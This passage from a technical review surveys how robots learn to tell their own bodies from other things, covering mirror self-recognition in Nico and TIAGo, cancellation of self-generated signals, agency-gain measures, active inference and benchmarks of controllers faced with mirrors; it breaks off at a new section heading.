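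Gold and Scassellati acknowledge that this task was not the mark test. Like Nico's first program, this one doesn't link the reflection to the arm. It also doesn't learn what Nico looks like, so it could not notice a mark, and it cannot match a place in the mirror to a place on the body. They did not think either ability would be very difficult to add, and pointed out that pigeons can be trained to use a mirror to find dots on their own bodies. In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) agree with them about the first step, recognizing oneself in the mirror. Timing may well be a better way to do this than a stored self-image, because it works regardless of clothing, size or viewing angle. But they consider it an open question how anyone converts the mark's position in the mirror into a place to reach for. Scassellati's laboratory later worked on the geometry. *Mirror Perspective-Taking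 with a Humanoid Robot*, by Hart and Scassellati, describes a robot that infers the viewpoint from which a mirror shows a scene and uses it as a virtual camera.

Nico is weaker evidence about animals than about other robots. Bahrick and Watson found that five-month-old infants can already tell a live picture of their legs from a recording, yet infants typically ignore rouge on their noses for another 10 to 15 months. If self-recognition required only matching movement, they should respond to the rouge sooner. Gold and Scassellati raise a similar problem, noting that Nico needed four minutes, while chimpanzees typically need a few days with a mirror and children need nearly two years. They suggest that children and apes learn richer models, which take longer to train and also predict *where* a movement should appear. A mirror violates that prediction, so the learner has to become flexible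 enough to accept the reflection anyway. This is a reasonable guess, but a defender of the social theory could say that the delay is the time it takes to develop social understanding, and Nico can't settle the question because it has no such delay.

In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati calls the method "this dumb simple algorithm" and says that success on a robot never means children do it the same way. He thinks maybe people should stop regarding mirror recognition as such a high-level ability. Gold told the Yale Daily News that even if chimpanzees do rely on motion, it isn't clear whether they use only its presence or absence, as Nico does, or some other quality of motion.

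The order in which Nico acquires its models has held up fairly well. In *Building a robotic self*, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026) still treat the match between felt and seen movement as a major part of mirror self-recognition, along with appearance. They see contrasting other people's perspectives with one's own as the next big challenge once the minimal abilities are in place. They also argue that the self cannot develop in isolation, so they would be unlikely to accept Nico as evidence that the social side is entirely unnecessary.

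### One bit per object

Most of Nico's remaining limits come from how little information its program uses. Like the time window, it can't distinguish two arms that swing in opposite directions at the same moments, or an arm from its shadow. This kind of comparison can also only rank the explanations it has. An electric fan moves too much for "inanimate" and at the wrong times for "self", so Nico would presumably classify it as "animate other". Gold and Scassellati note that their equations could use full joint angles instead of the single bit for motion, and a path through space instead of the single bit for the motors, but they chose the simpler version.

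The program also depends on other software to divide the picture into objects before it can classify them. That software removes the background, which means everything that has not moved since the experiment began, and discards patches of 100 pixels or fewer. It tracks each remaining patch by its overlap from frame to frame and counts it as moving if enough pixels enter or leave it. The threshold is four times the square root of the patch's area, or 200 pixels for a patch of 2,500. Nico's torso never moves, so it is removed with the background, and the robot recognises only its arm. Gold and Scassellati say that software using depth would have joined the arm to the rest of the body, so that the arm's movement determined the label for the whole body, but they did not build it.

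Newer systems can also learn the division into objects. In *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model*, Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) laid a simulated humanoid on its back under a rotating mobile and had it wave its arms. Their neural network receives camera images and joint readings and reconstructs both through two pathways, one for the self and one for the world. Only the self pathway has to reproduce the joint readings, so it tends to keep the parts of the picture that vary with the joints. This produces a mask that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs to the body. Nobody has to cut the arm out of the image first, although the simulation made the task easier by setting the robot and the mobile against an otherwise black background.

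## Predicting and subtracting the effects of the robot's own actions

Neither a time window nor Nico's later program can distinguish the robot's arm from one that swings the opposite way at the same moments. To tell them apart, the robot has to predict *what* a command will change, such as where its hand will appear or how its motors will sound, and treat anything it didn't predict as coming from outside.

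The robot can learn the forward model it needs from motor babbling, by recording its joint positions, each command and the sensor readings a moment later. Nobody has to label these examples, because the sensor readings are what the model should predict. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020) surveys systems that learn this way. One combined vision, touch, sound and joint readings at a piano keyboard, starting with no description of how the robot's joints connect.

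### Cancelling a whisker's own movement

*Adaptive Cancelation of Self-Generated Sensory Signals in a Whisking Robot* (Anderson, Pearson and colleagues, 2010) describes a mobile robot that sweeps 18 whiskers back and forth to find objects. A sensor at the base of each whisker picks up the vibration when the whisker hits something, but also picks up the whisker's own swing. To avoid false alarms, the robot needed a high threshold for detecting contact, which made it insensitive.

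Their program predicts the swing from a copy of the motor command and subtracts it, so that only the contact should remain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whisker's swing adds twice the command to the sensor reading, and that the robot reports a contact whenever more than 4 is left after it subtracts the swing's predicted effect. At the fourth moment below, the whisker touches something, which adds 6 to the reading.

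| Moment | Command | Sensed | Remainder, accurate model | Remainder, model 25% too low | Remainder, model 25% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 0 | **5** | −5 |
| 4 (contact) | 5 | 16 | **6** | **8.5** | 3.5 |

Without subtraction, no threshold can isolate the real contact, because the whisker's own swing reaches 20 and the contact only 16. With the accurate model, the robot detects only the real contact. If the model predicts too little, the robot also detects a false contact at moment 3, because it mistakes part of its own movement for an outside signal. If the model predicts too much, the robot misses the real contact, because it subtracts part of the outside signal along with its own movement. Both errors grow with the size of the movement, so a robot with a poor model makes most of its mistakes during large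 movements.

The program corrects its model by using the remainder as the error. If the model multiplies the command by 1.5 instead of 2, the remainder at moment 3 is 5. With a learning rate of one half, the rule changes the multiplier to

> 1.5 + 0.5 × (5 × 10) / 10² = 1.75,

which halves the mistake. The real program adjusts several such weights, since the signal depends on recent commands as well as the current one. It keeps learning as it runs, so it can adapt if a whisker breaks. Contacts disturb the weights too, but Anderson and colleagues assume that they are unrelated to the commands, in which case the disturbances average out. In a contact-detection task, the method significantly reduced false alarms.

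The assumption matters because if the robot's whiskers hit the same wall at the same point in every sweep, the contact would be as predictable from the command as the swing is. The program would then gradually learn to subtract the signal from the contact too.

### The sound of the robot's motors

Humanoid robots have a similar problem with hearing. They have many joints, and the motors sit closer to the microphones than whatever the robot is trying to hear. Engineers call the noise from these motors *ego noise*. Ince, Nakadai and colleagues (2009), in *Ego noise suppression of a robot using template subtraction*, investigated how to predict and remove this noise.

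Verena Hafner's group at Humboldt University in Berlin used the same noise to study agency. In *Body Representations for Robot Ego-Noise Modelling and Prediction* (2016), Schillaci, Ritter and colleagues used a forward model to predict the motor noise from joint readings and motor commands. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (2019) reports that the model removed more of the noise when the robot was moving than when it kept still and listened to a simulated robot move. In the second case, the robot's own joint readings and commands did not match the sound, so the prediction errors were larger.

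People also perceive stimuli they cause themselves as weaker than the same stimuli from other sources, an effect called *sensory attenuation*. The robot shows the same pattern, but whether attenuation indicates a feeling of agency is a separate question, even in people.

A robot that copes with self-caused noise is not necessarily predicting it. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) examines a simulated robot whose one sensor adds together the light around it and interference from its own motors. The robot can cope with this interference by predicting it or in other ways. An everyday example of coping without prediction would be a robot that stops its motors while it listens. To show that a robot uses a forward model, an experimenter has to examine the predictions or disrupt them, as Schillaci's group did by supplying inputs that did not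 match the sound.

### Removing the arm from the picture

Bechtle, Schillaci and Hafner applied the idea to vision in 2016, using a simulated humanoid that moved two joints. They divided the camera image into a 20 × 20 grid, and their model looked up the most similar movements in its memory to predict how many pixels would change in each square. *On the Sense of Agency and of Object Permanence in Robots* (Bechtle, 2017) describes two uses for the predictions. The robot could distinguish its own movements from external ones and suppress the predicted image of its arm so that an object behind the arm stayed "visible".

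*A Deep Convolutional Neural Network Model for Sense of Agency* (Lang, Schillaci and Hafner, 2018) repeated both experiments on a real Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot moved four joints of its left arm at random in front of a plain blue screen, and 500 commands yielded 23,945 training examples. A neural network took the four previous joint angles and the change in each as input and produced a 128 × 128 pixel greyscale image.

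They then ran 20 trials. In each, the robot carried out one new random command twice, once with nothing moving in view except possibly its own arm, and once with something else moving too, such as a person's hand. The error for each frame was the difference between the predicted and actual brightness, averaged over all pixels. It was higher with outside movement in all 20 trials, averaging about 27 compared with about 15 without it, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. In the other two, the arm was so close to the camera that it hid the outside movement in more than half of the frames. The consistent result across all 20 trials is more convincing than the significance tests, which count every frame as a separate observation even though neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

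Since each trial compares the same command with and without an intruder, the experiment doesn't show how well the robot would do with a single recording. As a rough check, a threshold of 20.8 would sort 39 of the 40 trial averages correctly, but someone could only have chosen it after seeing the results. A threshold of 25 would miss the outside movement in six trials.

The network's inputs limit what its prediction error can show. It receives no image of the current scene, so it always predicts a blue background, and a poster on the wall would raise the error as much as a moving hand of similar size and brightness. Lang and colleagues suggest adding visual input. The "motor command" in the training data is in fact the measured change in joint angle. If somebody pushed the arm, the network would receive the new angles and presumably predict the picture correctly, so the error would stay low.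 The error therefore shows whether the picture fits the robot's posture, which is closer to ownership than to agency.

In the second experiment, Lang and colleagues trained another network to predict only which pixels the arm would cover. They placed a ball where the arm would pass in front of it, then replaced the covered pixels with background. A standard circle detector found the ball in 28% of the original frames. It found the ball in 80% when the replacement pixels came from a picture taken beforehand without the arm, though this was an easy task because that picture already contained the ball. When the pixels came from whatever the robot had last seen at each spot, the detector still found the ball in 76%.

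Lang and colleagues relate this to *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The robot's version amounts to remembering pixels, so if someone took the ball away while the arm hid it, the corrected picture would keep showing the ball until the arm moved.

### Objects that move because the robot pushes them

When a robot pushes a toy truck, the truck moves in time with the robot's arm and the robot's commands help predict where it will go, yet the truck is not part of the robot. In *Yielding self-perception in robots through sensorimotor contingencies*, Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng (2017) used touch to deal with such cases. They covered a humanoid's arm with artificial skin, each cell of which contained an accelerometer, force sensors and a proximity sensor. The accelerometers, rather than joint readings, registered when the arm was moving.

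Their program divides the camera image into blocks of 5 × 5 pixels and estimates the probability that each block shows the robot's body. It updates these probabilities according to whether movement in the image coincides with movement sensed in the arm, rather than by predicting images from commands. It also estimates which way things are moving and shifts the probabilities along with them, so it doesn't need coloured markers or a method for tracking the arm. The camera misses slow motion, so visible movement starts slightly after sensed movement and ends before it, and the program adjusts the sensed signal to match.

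The program correctly identified 61% of the arm's pixels, and 75% when it also had a rough estimate of where the arm should be. When the arm was still, the overlap between the region the program marked and the arm's true region fell from 0.60 to 0.48, because there was no motion to match.

The touch sensors then let the robot find out which objects it could move. It labelled an object "usable" if the object was not part of its body and moved while the arm was moving and touching something. Over ten experiments it found 12 of 13 usable objects. In a test with a sticker printed to look like a solid object, the robot labelled a real toy truck as usable but not the sticker. A single camera could not have told the two apart by depth.

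Lanillos and colleagues defined usable objects to exclude the robot's own body. When they switched off self-detection, the robot labelled everything it attended to as usable, including parts of its own arm, while it was touching something. They take this as support for the view that a robot must know its own body to understand a scene, but their definition meant that removing self-detection was bound to cause errors. They acknowledge that designing a model around a theory risks building in the result.

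The order of events also helped, because the objects lay still while the arm moved towards them, giving the program time to classify them as external. A stick fixed in the robot's hand from the start would move whenever the arm did, so this method would presumably classify it as part of the body.

### A wall is predictable too

The subtraction does not justify a rule that whatever the robot predicts well must be itself, because anything that stays still is also easy to predict. In the Nao experiment, the easiest thing to predict was the blue screen, so by this rule the screen would be more "self" than the arm. Nico's second program avoided the problem because it had a separate explanation for inanimate objects.

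A better test asks whether knowing the action *improves* the prediction. The robot needs two predictors that are alike except that only one receives the action. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, calls the difference between their errors *agency gain*:

> agency gain = error without the action − error with the action

Some invented errors show how it works:

| In view | Error without the action | Error with the action | Agency gain |
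|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person walking past | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Robot's moving arm | 30 | 2 | 28 |

The prediction error is low for the wall and high for the person. The command changes neither error, and only the arm has a positive gain.

But agency gain measures influence, and a robot influences more than its body. The pushed truck has a positive gain, and so does the entire room when the robot pans its camera. The robot's own arm has no gain while it rests. Gain depends on how much the *variation* in the robot's actions explains, so even a moving arm may have none if it always does the same thing. In that case, the predictor without access to the action can learn the routine.

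### Adding one component at a time

Ye used this measure to study when a network that only predicts begins to separate its own effects from everything else. The system is simulated and very small, with no body or camera. Its world is four fluctuating numbers, and its action adds to one of them. The network has 192 units and a state that carries over from one step to the next. Most of the results come from a single run.

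Ye started with a network that could predict but not act, then gave it an action calculated from its own state. A control network received random actions with the same average, spread and persistence. When Ye disconnected the actions, the first network recovered to 74.8% of its earlier accuracy and the control to 57.2%. Ye takes this to mean that the first network had implicitly learned which changes it caused.

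However, when Ye trained the network to signal that it had just acted, during the 50 steps after an action ended, it succeeded only 12.3% of the time. Making the action stronger added 1.9 percentage points. Making the network's memory of its own state fade more slowly raised the success rate to at most 34%, and a more complex program for reading that state did worse than a simple one. The rate rose to 56.5% when Ye added one input, a running average of the size of recent actions.

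Ye calls this input proprioception and concludes that a network can use its own action to predict without representing that it is acting. The distinction is useful, but the improvement is not very surprising, because the new input is a fairly direct record of what the network has to report. It fades by 5% a step, so it still has about 8% of its strength after 50 steps. The extra input also made almost no difference to agency gain. Access to the action cut the prediction error by 80.7% with the extra input and 81.1% without it. The network therefore needed the action itself to separate self-caused change, and the extra input helped only with reporting it afterwards.

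The order of training also mattered. When the network learned to predict and to choose actions at the same time, the results varied widely with the learning rate. Training prediction first gave the best figure for reporting recent action, 66.3%.

Ye lists twelve alternatives that failed, and some of them would matter to anyone building a robot:

- A large, fully connected layer did not separate into "self" and "world" parts of its own accord.
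- When the network had to predict only what remained after subtracting a model of the world, it learned to predict "no change". It had become a detector of stillness, which is the wall problem again.
- With a single channel of input, the network detected another agent's actions less than 3% of the time.

When Ye trained the network directly to increase its agency gain, it settled on one constant action and the gain vanished. The network did better when it compared four possible actions and chose the one on which its two predictors disagreed most.

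Ye also fed the predictor a zero in place of the true action while the action continued to affect the signal. The error rose about 17-fold, so the predictor relied on the action. This alone doesn't prove that the action caused the change in the signal, since a predictor would rely just as heavily on an action that happened to coincide with some outside event. We know it did in the simulation because Ye wrote the rule that adds the action to the signal. A robot can get similar assurance from motor babbling, because outside events are unlikely to keep coinciding with random commands. A robot would also have to handle delays between its actions and their effects, which Ye's network mostly avoided because the action took effect immediately in nearly all of the experiments.

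### Letting self-caused events change later behaviour

Detecting that it caused something need not change what an agent does next. Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, built on Ye's code to study this in another small simulated agent. One of the agent's actions is immediately rewarding but harms it later. The agent has a memory of recent episodes, which Han can erase, and a set of slowly changing values that remain. An event alters the slow values in proportion to

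> ownership × agency × salience,

where each factor runs from 0 to 1 and salience is how much the outcome matters to the agent. Because the factors multiply, an event that the agent did not cause changes nothing, however important it is. Averaging them would give such an event a weight of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or two thirds.

Han compared the full agent with one whose slow values were fixed. Their agency gains were almost identical, at 0.828 and 0.825, and both avoided the harmful action while they could remember the episodes. After Han erased that memory, the full agent still avoided it in every run, but the fixed-value agent never did. In a harder task with 24 noisy inputs, the full agent avoided the harm 74% of the time and the fixed-value agent never did.

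This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because an agent with no lasting store has nothing left once its memory is gone. Two other versions are more informative, since their slow values could still change. One had no copy of its motor commands, and its agency gain fell to 0.5. In the other, Han shuffled the record of which events belonged to the agent, which left the gain at 0.828. Neither kept avoiding the harm. So in this system, lasting avoidance depended on both crediting the right events to the agent and having somewhere to store the result.

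## Recognising a mirror image by active inference

The robots in the previous section used prediction error to separate their own effects from everything else. When a robot's hand appears somewhere unexpected, the robot can also use this error to correct its estimate of its posture, or to move its arm until the hand is where it predicted. *Active inference* is a framework in which an agent does both, revising its beliefs and acting to reduce prediction error. It comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how the brain perceives and acts. In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) used the framework on a humanoid robot that classified its mirror image as itself.

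The robot, TIAGo, has a wheeled base, a torso that slides up and down, an arm with seven joints and a camera in its head. In these experiments it moved only the arm. It used the camera's flat image without the depth measurements, which a mirror distorts.

### Free energy as a sum of errors

Formally, the agent minimises a quantity called *free energy*. The agent can't directly observe the state of the world or its own body, so it has a model that gives a probability for every possible sensor reading. The *surprise* of a reading is the negative logarithm of its probability. Calculating surprise exactly is usually impractical because it requires considering every state that could have produced the reading. Free energy is easier to calculate and never lower than the surprise, so keeping it low keeps the surprise low.

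Lanillos, Meo and colleagues (2021), in *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents*, a survey of the field, show that if the noise follows a bell curve, free energy comes down to a sum of squared prediction errors. TIAGo has three:

> joint error = *q* − μ
>
> visual error = *v* − *g*(μ)
>
> goal error = μ′ − *f*(μ, ρ)

Here μ is the robot's current estimate, or "belief", of its joint angles, *q* is what the joint sensors read, and *v* is the position of the hand in the picture. The forward model *g* predicts that position from the joint angles. The last line compares the estimated speed of the joints, μ′, with the speed *f* that would take the hand towards its goal, ρ. For a single joint, and leaving out terms that don't depend on the errors, the free energy is

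> *F* = ½ × (joint error² / joint variance + visual error² / visual variance + goal error² / goal variance).

A large variance means that the robot expects a noisy signal, so an error in that signal counts for less.

The robot lowers *F* in small steps, changing both its belief and its velocity command, *a*:

> rate of change of μ = joint error / joint variance + *g*′ × visual error / visual variance + *f*′ × goal error / goal variance
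>
> rate of change of *a* = −Δ*t* × (joint error / joint variance + *g*′ × visual error / visual variance)

The slope *g*′ is how far the hand shifts in the picture for a small change in joint angle, *f*′ is the corresponding slope of *f*, and Δ*t* is the length of a time step. (These signs follow the algorithm in the paper. Its printed formula for the belief has the sensor terms the other way round, which would push the belief away from the evidence.)

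The two rules have opposite signs because the first moves the belief towards the sensor reading, while the second moves the joint towards the belief. If the robot's belief puts its elbow at 22 degrees and the sensor reads 20, the joint error is −2, so the first rule lowers the belief towards 20. The second rule has a minus sign, so it raises the elbow's velocity and moves the joint towards 22.

This is also how the robot moves on purpose. The goal term draws the belief towards a posture that would put the hand at its target, and the arm then follows the belief. In their survey, Lanillos and colleagues call this unusual in control engineering, because the robot's estimate of its own posture is deliberately wrong until it reaches the target. The advantage is that the robot needs no separate inverse model to work out which commands would produce a given movement. TIAGo's version adapts a model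 that Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng (2019) developed for another humanoid, the iCub, in *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots*.

### From a moving patch to a probability of "self"

Before TIAGo can judge whether the hand in the picture is its own, its software has to find a hand. It uses *optical flow*, which compares successive images to estimate which way each part of the picture is moving. The software takes the centre of the largest moving patch as the hand's position, measured as a fraction of the picture's width and height. It also sorts the directions of movement into a histogram with ten bins.

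A neural network then uses the histogram and the state and velocities of the arm's joints to estimate the probability that the robot's command caused this movement. Lanillos and colleagues trained this contingency classifier beforehand on the robot's left and right arm movements, and had to add cases with no movement so that it could cope with sensor noise. They justify this prior training by arguing that the robot could have learned the same thing by watching its arm directly, without ever seeing a mirror. The training probably carries over to the reflection because, in a flat mirror, the reflected hand moves left in the picture when the robot's hand moves to its left.

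A second network supplies the forward model *g*. It is a *mixture density network*, which outputs several bell curves for each posture, here four, instead of one predicted position. Each curve has a centre, a width and a weight. The software picks the most probable curve and uses its centre as the predicted position of the hand and its width as the uncertainty. The network is small, with a single hidden layer of 20 units. A backward pass through it gives the slope *g*′ used in both update rules.

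The visual error can now serve as evidence. For an error in one direction, the log-likelihood of seeing the hand where it is, if the robot's own model generated the picture, is

> −½ × (visual error / standard deviation)² + constant.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 picture widths. An error of 0.02 is 0.4 standard deviations and lowers the log-likelihood by 0.08. An error of 0.30 is six standard deviations and lowers it by 18. The difference of about 18 makes the first observation about 60 million times more likely than the second under the robot's model of itself, so a single image can be decisive.

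But this depends heavily on the standard deviation. At 0.20 picture widths, the same two errors would differ by only 1.1 units, or about three to one. Lanillos and colleagues found the choice of variances crucial, because the robot has to allow for its own noise but still reject somebody else's hand.

The software adds the logarithm of the contingency score to each image's log-likelihood. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.9 adds only 2.2 units, so a large error in position easily outweighs it. Lanillos and colleagues call this combination of prediction error and contingency a "double comparator", partly in answer to critics who think a match alone cannot explain agency.

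The software sums these values over time, converts the total back into a likelihood and uses two preset limits to rescale it to a number *p*. Finally, it smooths the result:

> new *p*(self) = old *p*(self) + *K* × (*p* − old *p*(self))

If *K* is 0.1 and *p* stays at 1, *p*(self) rises from 0.5 to 0.55 after one step and to about 0.83 after ten.

Lanillos and colleagues call *p*(self) a probability, but unlike Nico's second program, TIAGo does not compare rival explanations. It has a model only of itself, so it labels anything that fits this model badly as "other", whether a person, a curtain or its own arm after poor training.

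### Learning at the mirror

When TIAGo first waves at a mirror, it does not recognise itself. Its forward model has not learned where the hand appears in the reflection, so the visual error is large and *p*(self) stays low. This error triggers a round of learning. The robot keeps waving and collects hand positions that pass the contingency classifier, stopping after 200 samples or 20 seconds, and retrains the mixture density network on them.

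If nothing in view passes the classifier, the robot has nothing to learn from and answers "other". It also answers "other" if its retrained network still predicts badly. Evidence for "self" builds up only if the retrained network predicts well.

Lanillos and colleagues placed the robot at 10 random positions in front of a full-length mirror and ran 10 trials at each, always with the arm visible in the reflection. The robot waved by switching its goal between the left and right of the picture. Each goal lasted two seconds, and random delays within a three-second range made the waving irregular. In the trial the paper plots, the robot spent about 10 seconds learning and then kept waving until it reached a decision. It classified the reflection as itself in all 100 trials.

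They then ran the same number of trials with a similar robot facing TIAGo. Both robots made the same kind of movement, but the random delays kept them out of step. TIAGo could not learn to predict the other robot's hand from its own joint angles, so the visual error stayed large and TIAGo answered "other" every time. It also distinguished itself from an experimenter who stood in front of it and tried to copy it, though the paper doesn't give the number of trials. The scores were perfect, but the test covered only one type of robot and one gesture, and ten runs from the same position are hardly independent.

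The retraining also makes the successful predictions less impressive, because it teaches the robot where the reflection of its hand appears, and the robot passes by predicting that position. It could presumably do the same with its shadow on a wall. Like Nico's and Stoytchev's programs, this one does not connect the reflection with the arm. It uses one predicted position for each posture, and after retraining that position is in the mirror.

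Lanillos and colleagues say that robots still cannot pass the original mark test as animals do. Like Nico, TIAGo had no model of its own appearance and could not match a place in the reflection to a place on its body.

### A perfect copy and an unplanned imitation

Copying TIAGo is harder for a person than copying a robot that uses a time window, because a late copy is also in the wrong place. If the robot's hand crosses half the picture in a second, a copy that lags by a quarter of a second is an eighth of the picture's width behind.

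Retraining can't remove this error, because the forward model receives joint angles but not the direction of movement. The robot's arm passes through the same posture moving left and moving right, but the lagging copy is in a different place on each sweep. If the network learns the position halfway between, it is wrong by 0.125 widths on both sweeps. With a standard deviation of 0.05, that lowers the log-likelihood by about 3 units per image, or 31 over ten images.

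Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that the robot will identify another agent as itself if the two move in perfect synchrony, with no lag. They expected this, and point out that people would also feel agency over an arm that always moved in step with their muscle commands.

The failure occurs because the program uses no information about appearance. A perfectly synchronised copy therefore gives it the same data as a reflection, and a more accurate forward model would not help. The copy would have to be a mirror image, since an identical robot that faced TIAGo and followed the same commands would seem to move in the opposite direction. A person could hardly stay synchronised through random delays, but a second robot wired to TIAGo's commands could. Pushing TIAGo's arm could distinguish the two, because the reflection would move with the arm while a copy that followed only the commands would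 not.

In the experiments with another agent, TIAGo's arm sometimes mirrored the movements of the other robot's or person's hand, an unplanned effect that looked like imitation. The update rules suggest how this happens. The software takes the largest moving patch to be the robot's hand, even when it is somebody else's. The visual error then pulls the robot's belief towards a posture that would put its own hand there. This makes the belief differ from the joint readings, and the action rule moves the arm to reduce the difference. The visual term in the action rule pushes the other way, which may be why the effect appeared only sometimes. A program that classified the hand as "other" before letting it influence the belief would presumably not produce this mirroring.

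### What active inference adds to a forward model

The decision between "self" and "other" depends on the visual error and the contingency score. A plain forward model that takes the joint readings as input could supply the same kind of error, but Lanillos and colleagues don't compare such a model with active inference. Their results therefore don't show that a robot needs active inference to recognise its reflection, or even that active inference improves recognition.

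The benefit of active inference is that TIAGo can use the errors that classify the hand to correct its posture estimate and move its arm as well, weighting each signal by its reliability. This seems to help in control tasks. The survey by Lanillos and colleagues describes an industrial arm that combined camera images and joint readings by active inference. When the experimenters changed the gravity setting to that of Jupiter, it controlled the position of its hand better than the manufacturer's own controller. According to the survey, however, the effort saved on inverse models goes into designing or learning good forward models and goals.

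Much of TIAGo's success came from work its builders did outside the active inference. They trained the contingency classifier in advance, chose the waving movement and decided when the robot should retrain. They also arranged the scene so that the robot had only one moving patch to consider, and they list better image segmentation among the problems still to solve. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI models in front of a simulated mirror, similarly criticises robot mirror studies for typically simplifying the test or giving the agent strong prior knowledge.

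The chosen waving is a particularly important addition, because a person unsure whether a figure in a shop window is their reflection can find out by making an odd gesture. TIAGo only reduces its present errors, so it cannot plan such a test. Active inference can handle planning with *expected free energy*, the average free energy over the future that a plan would lead to. Minimising this quantity favours plans likely to bring sensations the agent prefers or to yield information. In principle, a robot that planned this way could wave because it was unsure whether it was seeing itself.

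### A simulated writer with a varying sense of agency

TIAGo's builders took the idea for their final smoothing step from *A Predictive Processing Model of Perception and Action for Self-Other Distinction* (Kahl and Kopp, 2018). The paper describes a simulated system that writes digits and estimates whether the writing it sees is its own. The system learned from digits that one person had written on a tablet. Its model has layers for single strokes, sequences of strokes and whole digits, and each layer predicts what the layer below should contain.

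At each step, the model calculates how well the strokes it sees match the strokes it intended, in both shape and timing, and moves its agency estimate towards the result:

> new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (match − old estimate), with *K* = *F* / (*F* + π)

*F* is the free energy of the layer for sequences and π is its precision, meaning the confidence assigned to it. TIAGo's *K* is fixed, but this *K* grows with free energy. The estimate moves halfway to the new value if *F* equals π, and three quarters of the way if *F* is three times π.

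When the model wrote a 9 and its visual feedback showed the 9, the agency estimate rose quickly to a high value. Kahl and Kopp then had it write a 1 while its visual feedback showed somebody writing a 3. The estimate rose slowly at first, because the two digits begin with similar strokes, and ended at about 0.2. The simulated joint feedback was correct throughout, but the agency estimate relied on vision, so the model lost its sense of agency even though it was writing the intended digit.

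The evidence is limited, as Kahl and Kopp more or less admit. Each scenario gives the same result every time because the simulation has no randomness and they switched learning off. They describe their results as purely qualitative. They also had to give the model a signal specifying which digit it intended to write. They anticipate the criticism that the agency estimate is little more than a tag on an action, and answer that it would do more in a larger model that also represents other people's beliefs. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (2021) addresses the related question of how an agent could use its sense of control to adapt its actions.

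### After TIAGo

Later work has extended the theory more than the robot experiment. *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (Bauermeister and Lanillos, 2022) adds emotion in a simulation. Its agent chooses between a mirror, a wall and a video of someone else, and prefers to see itself looking happy or neutral. When the agent is sad but not very aware of it, it goes to the mirror, sees an unexpected frown, and its valence (a measure of confidence in its own actions) falls. An agent more aware of its sadness stays away from the mirror for longer. The simulation assumes self-recognition and explores what might follow from it, since looking in the mirror automatically directs the agent's attention to its own expression.

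Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, studied where an agent's goals come from. TIAGo's programmers supplied its goals, whereas this simulated agent learns which sensations it usually has and prefers them, a learned preference the researchers call a *self-prior*. When they put a sticker on its left arm, the sensation no longer matched the usual pattern, and the agent reached for the sticker with its right hand. The researchers had not rewarded it for reaching or told it to remove stickers, but they had built in the general preference for familiar sensations. In the simpler of their two simulations, they also gave the agent an accurate model of what its actions would do.

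This agent's behaviour is closer to an animal's in the mark test than TIAGo's was, because the agent responds to a change in its own body and has a reason to reach for the sticker. TIAGo could recognise a reflection but had no reason to reach for a mark. However, the agent senses the sticker on its arm directly, so it has never had to find it in a mirror.

Robots with more general abilities don't seem to have learned to recognise mirror images as a by-product. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, tested five current AI systems that control robots on eight object-handling tasks, mostly in simulation. Without a mirror, the systems succeeded in 61% to 73% of attempts. Adding mirrors lowered success by between 10.8 and 56.7 percentage points, depending on the system, averaged over three arrangements: one upright mirror, two upright mirrors and a mirrored tabletop.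 GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that operated the robot through software tools, had the smallest average drop, but its success rate still fell from 65% to 47.5% on the mirrored tabletop.

Some robots reached for the reflection of an object, and others misjudged where the real object was. Because a mirror is also an obstacle, Liu and colleagues repeated the upright arrangements for two of the systems, using non-reflective panels of the same shape. In 25 of 120 trials with two mirrors, one system failed where it had succeeded with the panels, and in only 2 it succeeded where it had failed with them. For the other system, the figures were 42 and 3.

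The benchmark covers reflected objects, not self-recognition, but it suggests that TIAGo's solution would transfer badly to ordinary work. Robots in the benchmark must track a real object and its reflection at the same time, whereas TIAGo handled a mirror by retraining its only forward model to predict the reflection.

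## Picking out the robot's own body among several

TIAGo had only one moving patch at a time to accept or reject as its own body. A robot in a warehouse may have to choose among several bodies. A camera may show it with two people and a second robot of the same model, and nothing in the picture marks which body is its own.

Robots with ordinary learned controllers are bad at picking out their own bodies. These controllers turn camera images and joint readings into movements. According to *GeoProp* (2026), most of them compress the joint readings into a single summary, and the network has to learn how that summary relates to the image. In *Raising Body Ownership in End-to-End Visuomotor Policy Learning via Robot-Centric Pooling* (2024), Zhuang, Kyrki and Kragic tested two standard controllers on a real arm that had to reach for a can. One succeeded in 90% of 50 attempts and the other in 40%.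 When the researchers revealed a second arm of the same kind, success fell to 14% and 2%, so the controllers had apparently learned to respond to any arm in view.

Zhuang and colleagues added a module that compares the joint readings with each region of the picture and keeps the best match. With this module, the second arm lowered success only from 96% to 92%. But the training still required knowing where the robot was. The researchers used a roughly calibrated camera to cut the arm out of each picture, then pasted it onto random backgrounds, sometimes beside a cut-out of the same arm in another posture.

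In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that has to learn which body is its own from pictures in which nobody has labeled it, and without a description of its shape.

### Learning from moments instead of labels

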